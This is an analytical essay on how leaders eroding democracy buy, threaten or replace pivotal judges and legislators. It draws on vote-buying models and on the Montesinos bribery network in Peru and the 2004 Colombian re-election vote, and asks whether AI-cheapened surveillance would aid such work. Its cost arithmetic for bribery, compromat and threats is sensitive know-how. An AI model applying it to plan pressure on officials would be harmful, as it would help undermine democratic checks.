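# AI and pressure on individual officials whose votes can block a seizure of power

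## Why a single judge or legislator can matter, and how such a person is pressed

Elected leaders who dismantle a democracy usually do it in steps, such as a law that reshapes the electoral commission or a court ruling that lifts a term limit. Political scientists call this democratic erosion, the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other limits on power by an elected government. Most steps need the agreement of someone else, such as a judge, legislator, election commissioner or prosecutor, and sometimes a single refusal stops one. Governments have long used surveillance, stored records, bribes and threats to win over or frighten such people. Much of that work is reading and sorting, which large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read, summarise and write text, can do very cheaply. Whether cheaper reading and sorting would speed up democratic erosion depends on what made these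 operations hard in the first place.

### Who has to agree

In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor who has to agree before the status quo can change. In the United States, the constitution makes the president, the House and the Senate veto players over legislation. In a Western European coalition government, the member parties are veto players too, though no constitution names them.

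The difference between individual and collective veto players matters more for pressure on officials. A president with a veto is one person who decides whether to sign, while a court or chamber is a group, and a voting rule determines what counts as its agreement. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, assumed a simple majority. The later book also covers qualified majorities, such as the two-thirds that many constitutions require for an amendment.

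Tsebelis wanted to explain why some countries change their laws more easily than others, and took no side on whether easy change is good. In the case of erosion, the status quo is the set of limits on the leader, and a veto player who wants to keep those limits is an obstacle. In a footnote, Tsebelis excludes players who accept a change they dislike in exchange for something else, because including them would make almost any outcome possible. A bribe is such an exchange, so a theory of vote buying has to come from elsewhere.

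Within a collective veto player, the pivotal official is the one whose vote or signature decides whether the body blocks or allows a step. On a nine-judge court split four to four, that is the ninth judge. The margin is the number of further votes a leader needs. A government with 78 seats that needs 80 to amend the constitution has a margin of two. Officials are pivotal for a particular step, so the judge who settles a term-limit case may be irrelevant to the next step. Some steps matter far more than others. A decisive seizure is the step after which no legal and peaceful means can remove the ruler, for example a ruling that allows unlimited re-election to a president who already controls the counting of votes. People at the time may well not recognise it.

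### The work of pressing an official

Leverage is anything that makes an official comply, such as money, a favour, a pending prosecution or a threat. Co-optation uses rewards to win cooperation, and coercion uses threats. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) notes that Jeremy Bentham drew the same distinction, between "alluring" influence and the "painfully operating" kind. Compromat, a word borrowed from Russian, is damaging information about a person, true or false, that is held in order to control them. It works as a threat only while it stays unpublished. A bribe can become compromat if the payer keeps proof, which is why it mattered that Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief in the 1990s, filmed his own payoffs.

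An operation against an official involves five tasks.

1. Find who is pivotal. Somebody has to count votes and guess at leanings. Snyder (1991), in *On Buying Legislatures*, found that lobbyists who can set a separate price for each legislator pay the most to those slightly opposed to a change. Firm supporters need no payment and firm opponents cost too much. A wrong count wastes everything that follows.
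2. Gather information. This can mean records screening, the search of large stores of loan, tax or phone data for something usable against a person. It can mean spyware, software placed secretly on a phone or computer that copies its contents and can switch on its microphone or camera. It can also mean an informer, or an AI agent, an LLM that also acts, for example by searching the web.
3. Obtain leverage. A fact about somebody is not yet a hold on them. The operator needs something the official fears more than the consequences of a bad vote, or a reward large enough to make up for them.
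4. Deliver the offer or threat. Somebody has to approach the official and be believed, preferably without being recorded.
5. Check compliance. This is trivial after a public roll call and hard after a secret ballot. A judge can also vote as told and then write a ruling so narrow that it is of no use.

All five tasks carry exposure risk, the chance that the operation becomes public and damages those who run it. This risk grows with the number of people involved. Suppose each official approached has a 5 per cent chance of going to the press with proof, independently of the others. Approaching ten officials then carries a risk of about 40 per cent. The damage depends on working newspapers and courts, so a government that has already weakened both has less to fear.

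### Why a buyer may pay for more votes than the minimum

A buyer with a margin of two can spend less by buying more than two votes, provided that a rival gets a last chance to buy votes back (Groseclose and Snyder, *Buying Supermajorities*, 1996).

Suppose a buyer needs four votes to pass a change in a legislature of seven members who do not care how they vote, and a rival will spend up to 60 to stop it. If the buyer pays exactly four legislators, the rival needs to win back only one, so the buyer must pay each of them 60, for a total of 240. If the buyer pays five, the rival must win back two. Any two payments must then add up to 60, so 30 each is enough, for a total of 150. The table continues this calculation, and its last column assumes reluctant legislators who each need 20 just to become indifferent.

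| Legislators paid | Legislators the rival must win back | Total cost if they are indifferent | Total cost if they are reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 × 60 = 240 | 4 × 80 = 320 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 × 30 = 150 | 5 × 50 = 250 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 × 20 = 120 | 6 × 40 = 240 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 × 15 = 105 | 7 × 35 = 245 |

If legislators are indifferent, buying all of them costs the least. If they are reluctant, the best number to buy is six, because persuading a seventh costs more than the extra safety saves. The payments must also be level, because a clever rival will target the cheapest members first.

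How much the buyer must pay also depends on the voting rule. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, use the term "victory threshold" for the factor by which the first buyer's stake must exceed the rival's. For the seven indifferent legislators, it is 105 divided by 60, or 1.75. If the change needs five of the seven votes, three refusals block it, so the buyer must pay 140 and the factor rises to 2.33. Under unanimity, the buyer must pay 420.

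Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested a case close to the figures for reluctant legislators on students in Zurich. Students played the two buyers and a computer played the legislators, with 162 students taking part in the sessions with seven legislators. They mostly bought larger majorities where the theory predicts larger ones, but the exact numbers often differed from the predictions, and in the expensive case just described about a third of the first buyers offered nothing. The theory predicted less well when both buyers had to bid at the same time, as critics of the model think they do in real lobbying. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found a mistake in one of the model's mathematical conditions, which Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, conceded and fixed with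 an extra assumption. The arithmetic in the table does not depend on this correction.

How far this applies to a leader who is eroding a democracy depends on the rival. The opposition rarely offers cash, but it can promise a safe seat or threaten prosecution after the next election, and a constitution that requires two votes some months apart gives it time to do so. Where the opposition has nothing to offer, the buyer only has to overcome the reluctance of enough members to make up the margin. The model also leaves out the risk of exposure, which favours paying fewer people. If each person paid has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, paying seven people instead of four raises the chance of a leak from about 19 to about 30 per cent. A cautious buyer might willingly pay 240 to avoid that added risk.

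### How a promise to the decisive voter can cost almost nothing

In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2007) models a single vote buyer with no rival. Under certain conditions, the buyer can get a committee to pass a proposal while paying almost nothing, even if every member hates the proposal.

Dal Bó's 2004 draft of *Bribing Voters* describes three neighbours voting on a developer's plan, and a panel of three officials works the same way. A proposal needs two votes to pass, and each official loses 100 if it does. The buyer privately offers each official 1 for voting yes, plus another 100 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each official is then better off by 1 voting yes than voting no, however the other two vote.

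| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −100 + 101 = 1 |
| Both yes | −100 | −100 + 1 = −99 |

Voting yes is better by 1 in every row, so all three officials vote yes and the proposal passes. Because no single vote was decisive, the buyer owes nobody the 100 and pays only 3 in total. Each official ends up at −99, but would have ended up at 0 if all three had refused. Talking beforehand does not help, because an official who has promised to vote no still gains by breaking the promise. The final count does not expose the buyer either, since Dal Bó shows that the same method can produce a lopsided majority or a unanimous vote.

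The trick is easily defeated. Under unanimity every yes is decisive, so the buyer has to pay all three officials in full. If the buyer can offer only a fixed sum for a yes, the price is 200, enough to compensate two officials. The price is also 200 under a secret ballot, because the buyer can't see individual votes and can reward only the outcome. A spy on the panel who reported those votes would remove that protection. Political parties can also raise the price if they let members commit to rewarding those who hold out and punishing those who give in.

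The price also depends on whether officials care about their own vote as well as the result. Suppose each official who votes yes suffers a loss worth 20, in shame or lower re-election chances, whatever the others do. The buyer must now pay 60. If the personal loss is worth 300, the cheapest option is to compensate two officials completely, for 800. Judges on a constitutional court sign their rulings and live with them for the rest of their careers, so the near-zero price is probably a poor forecast for them. It is a better forecast where officials don't have to answer for their individual votes.

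A more basic limit is that the method works only if there are more persuadable officials than the buyer needs. If four judges are loyal to the buyer, four will never give in and one is undecided, the undecided judge's vote is certain to be decisive, so a buyer who promises to pay for a decisive vote will have to pay the full price. Dal Bó also assumes that the officials believe the buyer, though they could not enforce an illegal promise in court.

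### How threats lower the price

"Plata o Plomo?", by Dal Bó and colleagues, adds coercion to a model of bribery. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead", refers to the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave to judges. In the model, an official will do a corrupt favour only if the bribe makes up for the guilt, the trouble of keeping it secret and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a pressure group that can only offer bribes has to pay 100. If it can also threaten a punishment that the official would pay 60 to avoid, a bribe of 40 is enough, because refusing has become worse by 60. In general, a threat lowers the bribe needed by the size of the threat.

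Threats are attractive to a group because it carries them out only against officials who refuse. Some officials cannot or will not accept any terms, and the more of them there are, the more often the group must bear the cost of punishment. In the model, the first small amount of either bribery or threats costs almost nothing, so an active group always uses both. When threats become cheaper, the group threatens more and pays less, and other groups that previously did not find it worthwhile start pressuring officials too.

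The official loses 60 either way, because refusing brings a punishment of 60, while accepting brings in 40 and costs 100. If the salary is 200, the job is worth only 140, and anyone who can earn more than that elsewhere stays away. Dal Bó and colleagues use outside earnings as a measure of ability, though a crude one, and conclude that threats lower the quality of officials. For democratic erosion, it also matters whether threats drive out honest people in particular. In this model they do not, because honest and corruptible officials lose the same amount.

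Besides violence, Dal Bó and colleagues count legal harassment and smear campaigns as threats, and a government with compromising material and a friendly prosecutor can use both. They argue that a smear works as long as the public cannot tell a planted accusation from the work of honest reporters or prosecutors. A smear that people can trace to its source is a much weaker threat, because it can suggest that the target refused to cooperate.

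### Pressing an official or replacing one

Pressure and replacement are substitutes, so a leader who cannot sway a judge may be able to install a different one. Dismissal, impeachment and a lower retirement age remove sitting judges, while court packing adds seats and fills them with loyalists. On a nine-judge court with four loyal members, the leader can get the same ruling by pressuring one more judge into joining them or by adding two seats and winning six votes to five.

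Replacing an official happens in public and usually requires a law, but it settles later cases too, and nobody has to check how a loyalist votes. In Tsebelis's terms, the court is then absorbed, meaning that its preferences lie among those of the other veto players and it no longer changes any outcome, even though it keeps its formal powers. Pressuring an official is quieter and can work within days, but it secures only one vote and may have to be repeated for the next case.

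Threats can also force officials out so that they can be replaced. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Dal Bó and colleagues report that two months later FARC had killed two mayors and 222 had resigned. A prosecution or a smear can also force an official out, and a leader who fills the vacancy no longer needs leverage over the person who left.

Making it easier to pressure officials therefore helps a leader least when the leader already has the votes to pack the court. It helps more when the leader is one or two votes short of a packing law, and the most likely targets are then the legislators who would have to pass it.

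## Peru, 1990 to 2000: bribes, wiretaps and videotapes

Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won Peru's presidency in 1990, during hyperinflation and a war with Maoist guerrillas. In April 1992 he closed Congress, suspended the constitution and dismissed many Supreme Court judges. In 1993 voters approved a new constitution that allowed a president two terms in a row, and Fujimori won again in 1995. To stay in office after 2000 and still pass for an elected president, he needed the constitutional court, Congress and the elections board to agree, or at least not to block him.

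Vladimiro Montesinos arranged much of this. The army had dismissed him on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and he had then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Under Fujimori, he in practice ran the national intelligence service, the Servicio de Inteligencia Nacional (SIN). He bribed judges, politicians, election officials and media owners, asked for receipts, had some of them sign contracts, and filmed many of the meetings. Peruvians call the recordings vladivideos. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the prices he paid to compare the cost of neutralising each check on presidential power.

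### What the records cover

McMillan and Zoido got some of the receipts from a Peruvian journalist. They also had transcripts of 66 meetings, the reports of congressional inquiries, and testimony that subordinates gave in exchange for shorter sentences. Such witnesses have reasons to lie, so the two looked for a second source wherever they could.

Their data cover only 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working towards a third term for Fujimori, and contain little about how he built the network. A room in Peru's Congress holds more than 1,600 of the videos, and the public has seen only a fraction of them. The catalogue of recordings at LUM, a memorial museum in Lima, cites transcripts from the same three years. The records of payments to judges have large gaps. Blackmail has left far less of a record than bribery, probably because there is no signed receipt when someone gives in to a threat.

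Peru's supreme court later confirmed the outline, relying on Fujimori's guilty plea. The Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República's *Sentencia* (2009) ruled on charges against him over wiretaps, payments to members of Congress and the purchase of media outlets. The court took the prosecution's account as established because Fujimori had accepted it. According to JURIST's *Peru ex-president Fujimori sentenced to 6 years for illegal wiretapping and bribery* (2009), the plea spared him hearings and brought six years in prison instead of the eight that prosecutors wanted. CTV News reported that at an earlier trial Fujimori had argued that he knew nothing of the money and that Montesinos was buying support for a coup against him.

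### Three judges and a third term

In August 1996 a new law "interpreted" the two-term limit to exclude terms that had begun before the 1993 constitution, so Fujimori's second term counted as his first. The Lima Bar Association challenged the law before the new Constitutional Tribunal, whose statute required the votes of six of its seven judges to strike down a law. Any two judges could therefore save this one, and two opposed overturning it.

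The other five judges could instead declare the law inapplicable to Fujimori's own candidacy, which required only a simple majority. On 27 December 1996 they adopted a draft ruling that did so, by five votes to two. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights described in *Case of the Constitutional Court v. Peru* (2001) how this majority shrank within three weeks. One of the two dissenters removed the draft, calling it proof of a scheme to stop the president's re-election. Within days, a campaign of harassment began against the judges who had signed it. Two of the five then asked for a fresh vote and abstained, saying they had already given their opinions in their university department.

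On 14 January 1997, 40 members of the governing party wrote to the Tribunal demanding that it rule only on whether the law was constitutional, and not on whether it applied. On constitutionality, two votes were enough for the government to win. The Tribunal rejected the letter as an act of pressure. Two days later the ruling against a third term became final, with three votes in favour and four abstentions.

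It is not established whether pressure made the two judges drop out. Their stated reason may have been sincere, although a reason that held in January presumably held in December too. There is better evidence of pressure on Delia Revoredo Marsano, one of the three who stood firm. She testified that the three had faced bribes, threats and harassment, and that the SIN had tapped her family's telephones. Because she had immunity as a judge, the attacks focused on her husband, and the authorities reopened an old vehicle-smuggling case against him. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights listed the harassment of Revoredo among the proven facts. Peru had refused to take part in the proceedings, so the court could accept allegations the state left unanswered if they were consistent with the other evidence. The claim that the SIN tapped the telephones rests on Revoredo's word, though it is consistent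 with the wiretapping that Fujimori admitted in 2009.

None of this changed Revoredo's vote. In February 1997 Congress set up a committee to look into her complaints and expressly barred it from examining the Tribunal's rulings. The committee, led by Martha Hildebrandt, examined them anyway. The Bar Association had asked for the ruling to be clarified, and Revoredo and the two colleagues who had voted with her, Manuel Aguirre Roca and Guillermo Rey Terry, had replied that there was nothing to clarify. The committee accused the three of sending that reply in the Tribunal's name without the right to do so. Congress dismissed them on 28 May 1997. Some of the 40 letter-writers had sat on the committees that handled the case, and the Inter-American Court found that the judges had not had an impartial hearing.

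Congress removed these judges by dismissing them rather than through compromat. This achieved more than a successful threat would have, because Congress left the three seats empty. Striking down a law took six votes and only four judges remained, so the Tribunal could not strike down any law until late 2000. Two vacancies would have had the same effect. Dismissal required a congressional majority, perhaps a larger one than Fujimori had. Jorge Avendaño, a lawyer and former member of Congress, told the Inter-American Court that appointing a judge took two thirds of Congress and that removing one should have taken the same, which the government did not reach.

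Opponents of the third term next sought a referendum, which needed 48 of the 120 votes in Congress. On 27 August 1998 they got 46. Another 67 members voted against, one abstained and six stayed away, according to the Congreso de la República's *Qué fue del referéndum*, in which a congressman accuses the sponsors of submitting forged signatures. Any two of the seven who abstained or stayed away could have supplied the missing votes. In a column for El Sol (1998), the same congressman recalled that half an hour into the session it was clear the request would fail and that his own vote was no longer decisive. He described fear of the media, of the crowd outside and of the growing violence in the chamber. That pressure came from people who wanted the referendum, and neither account contains evidence of a bribe.

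### Provisional judges and the elections board

Most Peruvian judges were much easier to pressure than the members of the Tribunal. In 1995 Fujimori created a class of "provisional" judges whom the government could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73 per cent of the judiciary. In the lower courts Montesinos had some power over which judge heard which case, so he could send a sensitive case to a friendly judge. The Supreme Court decided by majority, so he needed only three of its five judges.

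A senior judge usually received $5,000 to $10,000 a month in bribes, two or three times the official salary. That is little for a ruling that could be worth millions. But a judge who can be dismissed at any moment already faces a threat, and in the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, a smaller bribe is then enough. The receipts don't show how much of the low price was due to fear of dismissal.

McMillan and Zoido think honest judges kept quiet about their colleagues because of the state of the media. The main television channels were under contract, so few people would have heard the judges, and the tabloids on Montesinos's payroll could have smeared them. Those tabloids ran hundreds of stories against journalists who investigated the government, calling them things like "a mental midget" and "undercover terrorist".

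The National Elections Board made the final decision on who could stand. In October 1994 it ruled that Fujimori, by running in 1995, was using his right to re-election under the 1993 constitution. On that reading he could not serve another term, yet the board let him stand in 2000. Montesinos was by then paying some of its members. One video shows him offering a Supreme Court judge the presidency of the board, with an extra $10,000 a month, medical care and personal security. Another member negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an education in the United States for his daughter, and Montesinos added a first-class air ticket. The records prove payments and favours, but not that a particular member would have voted differently without them. The board's members also knew what had happened to the three judges in 1997.

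### Listening and watching

Montesinos tapped the telephones of allies as well as enemies. Twenty-five screens on a wall of his office showed live pictures from hidden cameras in the presidential palace, Congress, the courts, central Lima and the airport. "We live on information," he said in one recording. He used the information to find people worth approaching and to check that those he had paid were doing what they had agreed to do.

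The wiretapping charges that Fujimori accepted in 2009 concerned 28 politicians, journalists and businessmen, including Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the former secretary-general of the United Nations. The SIN surely listened to more people than that, since prosecutors could bring charges only for victims they could name.

People had to do the monitoring, and they did it in real time. Montesinos told the owner of a television station that he followed the news broadcasts around the clock and added up the minutes given to each activity, for and against. In an August 2000 recording in the LUM catalogue, a woman spends about eleven minutes describing cars arriving at a property in Lima.

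The SIN also collected sexual material for blackmail. Its agents fitted a brothel with hidden cameras, and Montesinos used the tapes to pressure people, reportedly including military officers. McMillan and Zoido discuss this only briefly, give no prices, and name no judge or legislator who changed a vote because of such a tape. After Montesinos went to prison, the judges in his case gave dozens of the tapes to the Catholic Church to return to the people filmed, which took most of the evidence out of circulation. The available evidence doesn't show whether blackmail mattered a great deal in Peru or hardly at all.

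### Deals that no court would enforce

A legislator can take a bribe and then vote as before, and the payer can hardly sue. Montesinos had the members of Congress who changed parties sign three papers: a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party, and a "commitment of honour" on congressional letterhead. In one such commitment, dated 22 April 2000, a congressman leaves his party for the whole five-year term and promises to take instructions directly from "the bearer of this document". Peruvian law voids such contracts, but the signature was still valuable as compromising material.

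Monthly instalments did more to stop people from defecting. Most members of Congress who signed got a first payment at signing and the same sum each month afterwards. A member who was paid $20,000 a month and expected the payments to continue would give up as much as $1.2 million by defecting at the start of a five-year term. Montesinos never risked more than one month's payment.

Montesinos had a written contract with Channel 2, a television station. He paid $500,000 at the start of each month, and the station gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he was to destroy once the station had done what it agreed to do. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 per cent a day, rising to 5 per cent after a week. In return, he could review each day's news before broadcast, and the station could air nothing about politics without his written approval. The contract referred to him only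 as "the Contractor", and he kept the sole copy. In a draft of their study, McMillan and Zoido note how odd it was that such a document included a statement of its own legal value.

Montesinos did not bargain especially hard with the people he bribed. When one congressman turned down five thousand a month and asked for twenty thousand, he agreed. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he deliberately paid people more than he had to so that they would want to keep dealing with him. He also claimed to avoid violence, and rejected a subordinate's idea of sending death threats to a television owner. He ran death squads, so his claim deserves little trust. But their victims were mostly peasants and students, and he may have calculated that threatening one prominent person would make others unwilling to deal with him.

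Montesinos had several reasons to film his own crimes. He made sure the camera caught the other person accepting the cash, and he told some of them that it was running. Anyone who thought of denouncing him knew that he could expose them too. Publishing a tape would also ruin Montesinos, so he could carry out this threat only once everything had collapsed. The tapes gave him better protection against President Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss a man with the evidence to destroy him. Montesinos probably also used the tapes as records, because he was dealing with more than 1,600 people and had to keep track of who had promised what.

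### Buying a majority in Congress

In the general election of April 2000, Fujimori's party, Perú 2000, won 51 of the 120 seats, ten short of a majority. In April and May Montesinos bribed twelve opposition members, who joined Perú 2000 and brought it to 63 seats. He bribed five others to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues. The 17 he bribed made up about a quarter of the 69 opposition members.

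If exactly ten members had switched sides, each would have been pivotal and could have demanded more money by threatening to go back. With twelve, the majority would survive if two left, which protected Montesinos from such demands. McMillan and Zoido compare this to Groseclose and Snyder's argument for buying more votes than the minimum. The resemblance is loose, since nobody was trying to buy the twelve back.

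The known monthly payments to nine of the twelve switchers total $180,000. One of the other three apparently took no money, only help in court. The informers' monthly payments total $62,000. Most individuals got between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, when a member's official pay was about $4,500 a month plus the same again for expenses. One congresswoman got $50,000 after three weeks of bargaining in which her husband, a mayor, advised her. Many received extras, such as a car, campaign money or a favourable judge. The 2009 charges mention 13 bribed members of Congress, one more than the twelve switchers counted here.

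Six members of Fujimori's own party were also on the payroll, for a combined $103,000 a month. In Snyder's model of vote buying, firm supporters need no payment. Fujimori had entered politics without a party and had to build one, which may be why so little of his support was firm.

### What each check cost

| Whom Montesinos paid | Cash per month | How good the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, for a majority in Congress | Under $300,000 | Sums for most individuals, from testimony and congressional reports |
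| Judges | About $250,000 | Receipts for about $100,000, the rest an assumption |
| Television channels | Over $3 million | Signed contracts and videos for the largest channels |

The figure for judges is the weakest. McMillan and Zoido added up receipts worth about $100,000 and guessed that the payments were monthly, though they had video evidence of this in only one case. A published account listed 26 more judges as bribed but gave no amounts. For these, McMillan and Zoido assumed $3,000 a month for each of the 15 ordinary judges and the going rate for the 11 Supreme Court judges. These assumed payments make up three fifths of the total for judges.

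Montesinos may also never have paid the television channels and the members of Congress in full in the same month. The contracts with the two channels for which dates survive ran from November 1999 to April 2000, the months of the election campaign, and he bought the members of Congress in April and May. This hardly affects the comparison, because the gap in payments is so wide. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, got $1.5 million a month, five times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

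By 2000 the SIN had a budget of about $1.5 million a month. About $375,000 of that went to operating costs and salaries, and Montesinos could spend the rest without accounting for it. The interior ministry and the armed forces gave him about $750,000 more in cash. These funds did not cover the television bribes, so he also drew on state contracts and on partners in arms deals and other illegal businesses.

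From these accounts, we can roughly estimate how much AI might have saved Montesinos. If software had done all of the SIN's work for free, he would have saved some $375,000 a month, about a tenth of what he paid in bribes. The savings would not have paid for a television channel, though cheaper eavesdropping might have helped him in other ways, such as by catching a disloyal employee sooner.

### Why television cost so much more

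McMillan and Zoido's main explanation is that Montesinos could replace a politician or judge who asked for too much. He needed ten members of Congress and did not care which ten. But he had to silence every widely watched television channel, because a single one left free could broadcast whatever the others suppressed. If silence on all channels is worth $10 million to the buyer and silence on all but one is worth nothing, the last owner to sign can demand a large part of the $10 million, and every owner can claim to be the last.

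They add that the stakes were higher with the media. A citizen who learns of a crime by the government gains little by protesting alone, and will protest only if many others are likely to join. People therefore need to know about the crime and also know that others know. A national broadcast achieves this, while a rumour or a small newspaper does not. In their notation, the value of control is V(M, J), where M is 1 if Montesinos controls the media and 0 if not, and J is the same for the judiciary. They argue that V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) is zero or less, so control of the judges is a useful addition to control of the media but cannot make up for losing it.

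A simpler explanation for the larger bribes to television channels is that their owners were richer than judges. A payment of $5,000 to $10,000 a month was worth two or three times a senior judge's salary but would have meant little to a media proprietor. McMillan and Zoido accept that this is part of the explanation, but reply that the channels were deep in debt, which is said to be why the owners were willing to take bribes. Channels 2 and 4 together owed one bank about $13 million. The reply is not conclusive, because $10,000 a month would also have made little difference to a company that owed millions.

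The smaller channels took smaller bribes. Channel 9 took $50,000 to dismiss two journalists, and Channel 13 dropped a popular commentator in exchange for business help and favours in court. If only the power to hold out mattered, these channels should have been expensive too. Price seems to have followed audience size, which fits the argument about stakes and the argument about wealth equally well.

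A low price also does not show that a check was weak. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, for example, had been loyal to the government, but in 1997 his channel reported on torture by the SIN and on Montesinos's income. He later said that he had turned down $19 million for control of the news. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which he needed to own a channel legally, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders. McMillan and Zoido list payments of $5,000 and $3,000 to judges connected with the case. Payments this small could help the government take a channel that its owner would not sell for millions. But the takeover also caused demonstrations in Lima, a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives and a case before the Inter-American Court, whose jurisdiction Peru then tried to withdraw from.

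If the argument about substitutes is right, a judge whose single vote settles a term-limit case is like a television owner rather than a congressman, because nobody else can supply what the leader needs. Such a judge should be expensive to bribe, which makes threats and removal more attractive. The government used both against the Constitutional Tribunal.

### The Kouri tape

The one channel Montesinos left alone was Channel N, a cable service with a few tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to the owners of *El Comercio*, an old and financially sound newspaper. He may have thought the channel too small to bother with, or known that its owners would refuse a bribe.

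Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, bookkeeper to the intelligence chief, Montesinos, took a tape from his office that showed him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Two other opposition members obtained it, and one of them showed it at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000. Montesinos told the television owners to play it down. "If I am screwed, then so are all of you," he said, according to a later reconstruction. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without a subscription. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan from Montesinos, which probably helped to spread the story. The other channels then defied Montesinos and broadcast the tape too.

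When Fujimori threatened to dismiss him, Montesinos replied that he could "set the prairie on fire", meaning he could release his other tapes. The tapes no longer protected him once the scandal was public, because Fujimori's position was collapsing anyway. Within weeks Montesinos was a fugitive.

Exposure does not always have this effect. In the same year, an opposition politician in Ukraine released secret recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma ordered officials to harass opponents and manipulate a vote. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma waited them out. In Peru, the economy had grown by only 1.2 per cent a year since 1998, and people had protested against a rigged presidential election a few months earlier. McMillan and Zoido also think that the pictures mattered. Newspapers had reported corruption for years, and Montesinos had always been able to deny it and accuse somebody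 else, but this was hard to do when a video showed him with the cash in his hands.

The majority he had bought did not last until the end of the year. In November the opposition removed Martha Hildebrandt, by then the president of Congress, whom it accused of blocking investigations of Montesinos (Los Angeles Times, *Fujimori Ally Ousted From Post*). Her successor, Valentín Paniagua, was the first opponent of Fujimori to lead Congress in eight years (Los Angeles Times, *Peru's Congress Elects Anti-Fujimori Leader*). Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. On 17 November 2000 Congress annulled the dismissal of Aguirre Roca, Rey Terry and Revoredo and restored them to the Tribunal. Paniagua, who had been one of their defence lawyers in 1997, signed the resolution.

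## Single votes on constitutional change: Colombia, 2004 to 2010, and Mexico, 2024

Montesinos needed ten more members of Congress for a majority, but in Colombia in 2004 and Mexico in 2024, governments trying to amend the constitution were only a vote or two short. Colombian courts later established in detail what officials offered for the missing votes, while the evidence from Mexico is mostly press reports and suspicion.

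### The committee vote of June 2004

Colombia's 1991 constitution did not allow presidents to be re-elected. An amendment to let President Álvaro Uribe run again had its first debate in the Senate and then went to a 35-member committee of the House of Representatives. On 1 June 2004, 18 of the 35 met at a colleague's home and agreed to propose shelving it. Only 16 members were ready to vote for the amendment.

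Two of the 18, Yidis Medina and Teodolindo Avendaño, were temporarily filling other people's seats, and the press had already named them as undecided. Colombia's supreme court, the Corte Suprema de Justicia, noted in its original judgment on the ministers involved that the journalist Daniel Coronell had interviewed Medina and told her how much her vote mattered.

The same court recounted the next two days when it upheld the convictions in *SP2641-2024* (Corte Suprema de Justicia, 2024). On the morning of 2 June the government gathered its supporters at the presidential palace and decided to contact Medina. Iván Díaz Mateus, whose seat she was filling, put her in touch with the interior minister, Sabas Pretelt. At the palace she met Alberto Velásquez, head of the president's administrative office, which kept a program listing all government posts in the country. He offered her the right to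 choose the director of a public clinic in Barrancabermeja, and a job in a state welfare agency for her associate César Guzmán. That afternoon the minister of social protection, Diego Palacio, met Avendaño behind closed doors and offered him a notary's office, along with contracts for his daughter-in-law. That night he confirmed the clinic offer by telephone.

Medina also faced a threat from Díaz, who warned her that he might take back his seat and that Guzmán could lose his job. In a separate case, the Supreme Court convicted Díaz of abusing his position by making this threat. The offer and the threat worked together, much as in the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, although here the government made the offer and a fellow politician made the threat.

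On 3 June Medina told reporters that she had changed her mind. Germán Navas Talero, who opposed the amendment, argued that she had a conflict of interest because the government had promised investment in her region. She then declared the conflict, Pretelt urged the committee to disregard it, and the committee let her vote. Avendaño answered the roll call and then left without an excuse. In the early hours of 4 June the committee refused to shelve the amendment by 18 votes to 16, then approved it by the same margin. The Corte Constitucional's *SU490/16* (2016) gives the same tally for the approval.

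The Supreme Court called both members' conduct decisive because the 18 signatories together could have stopped the amendment. With everyone else's vote unchanged, the four possible combinations of the two members' choices give the following results.

| Medina | Avendaño | Votes to shelve | Votes against shelving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the agreement | Keeps to the agreement | 18 | 17 |
| Keeps to the agreement | Leaves | 17 | 17 |
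| Changes her vote | Keeps to the agreement | 17 | 18 |
| Changes her vote | Leaves | 16 | 18 |

Medina's vote was enough by itself to pass the measure, while Avendaño's absence alone would have produced a tie. The government still had reason to pay for his absence, because on 2 June it could not be sure that Medina would keep her word. His absence may also have been easier to obtain than his vote, because he never had to publicly support a measure he had signed a paper opposing. The government would have saved nothing by promising to pay only if a vote proved decisive, because both members could read in the newspapers that their votes probably would be.

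### How the deal came out

The government rewarded the votes with appointments. Medina's candidate for the clinic, Carlos Correa, got the post on 3 June, the day of the session. Guzmán did not get the planned job because people in Barrancabermeja had heard about it, so the government gave it to another of Medina's nominees. People who got jobs through Medina signed promissory notes in her favour. Avendaño had to wait until 2005, when the government created a new notary's office in Bogotá and Medina helped to find someone who would take part in its illegal sale. His daughter-in-law got her contract in mid-2005.

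Medina had some protection in case the government broke its promises. Two months after the vote, she recorded an interview with Coronell about how the government had won her over, and he withheld it at her request for almost four years. Montesinos had filmed the people he bribed, but here the person who took the bribe controlled the recording. Pretelt was still listening to her complaints when he was ambassador to Italy, and he worried about a book she planned to write.

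Navas Talero had reported Medina to the Supreme Court on 7 June 2004, but in February 2005 the court declined to open a formal investigation. It accepted her explanation that she had changed her vote to get investment for her region. After Coronell released the interview in April 2008, the court reopened the case and Medina confessed.

| Person | Date of sentence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yidis Medina | 26 June 2008 | 47 months and 26 days |
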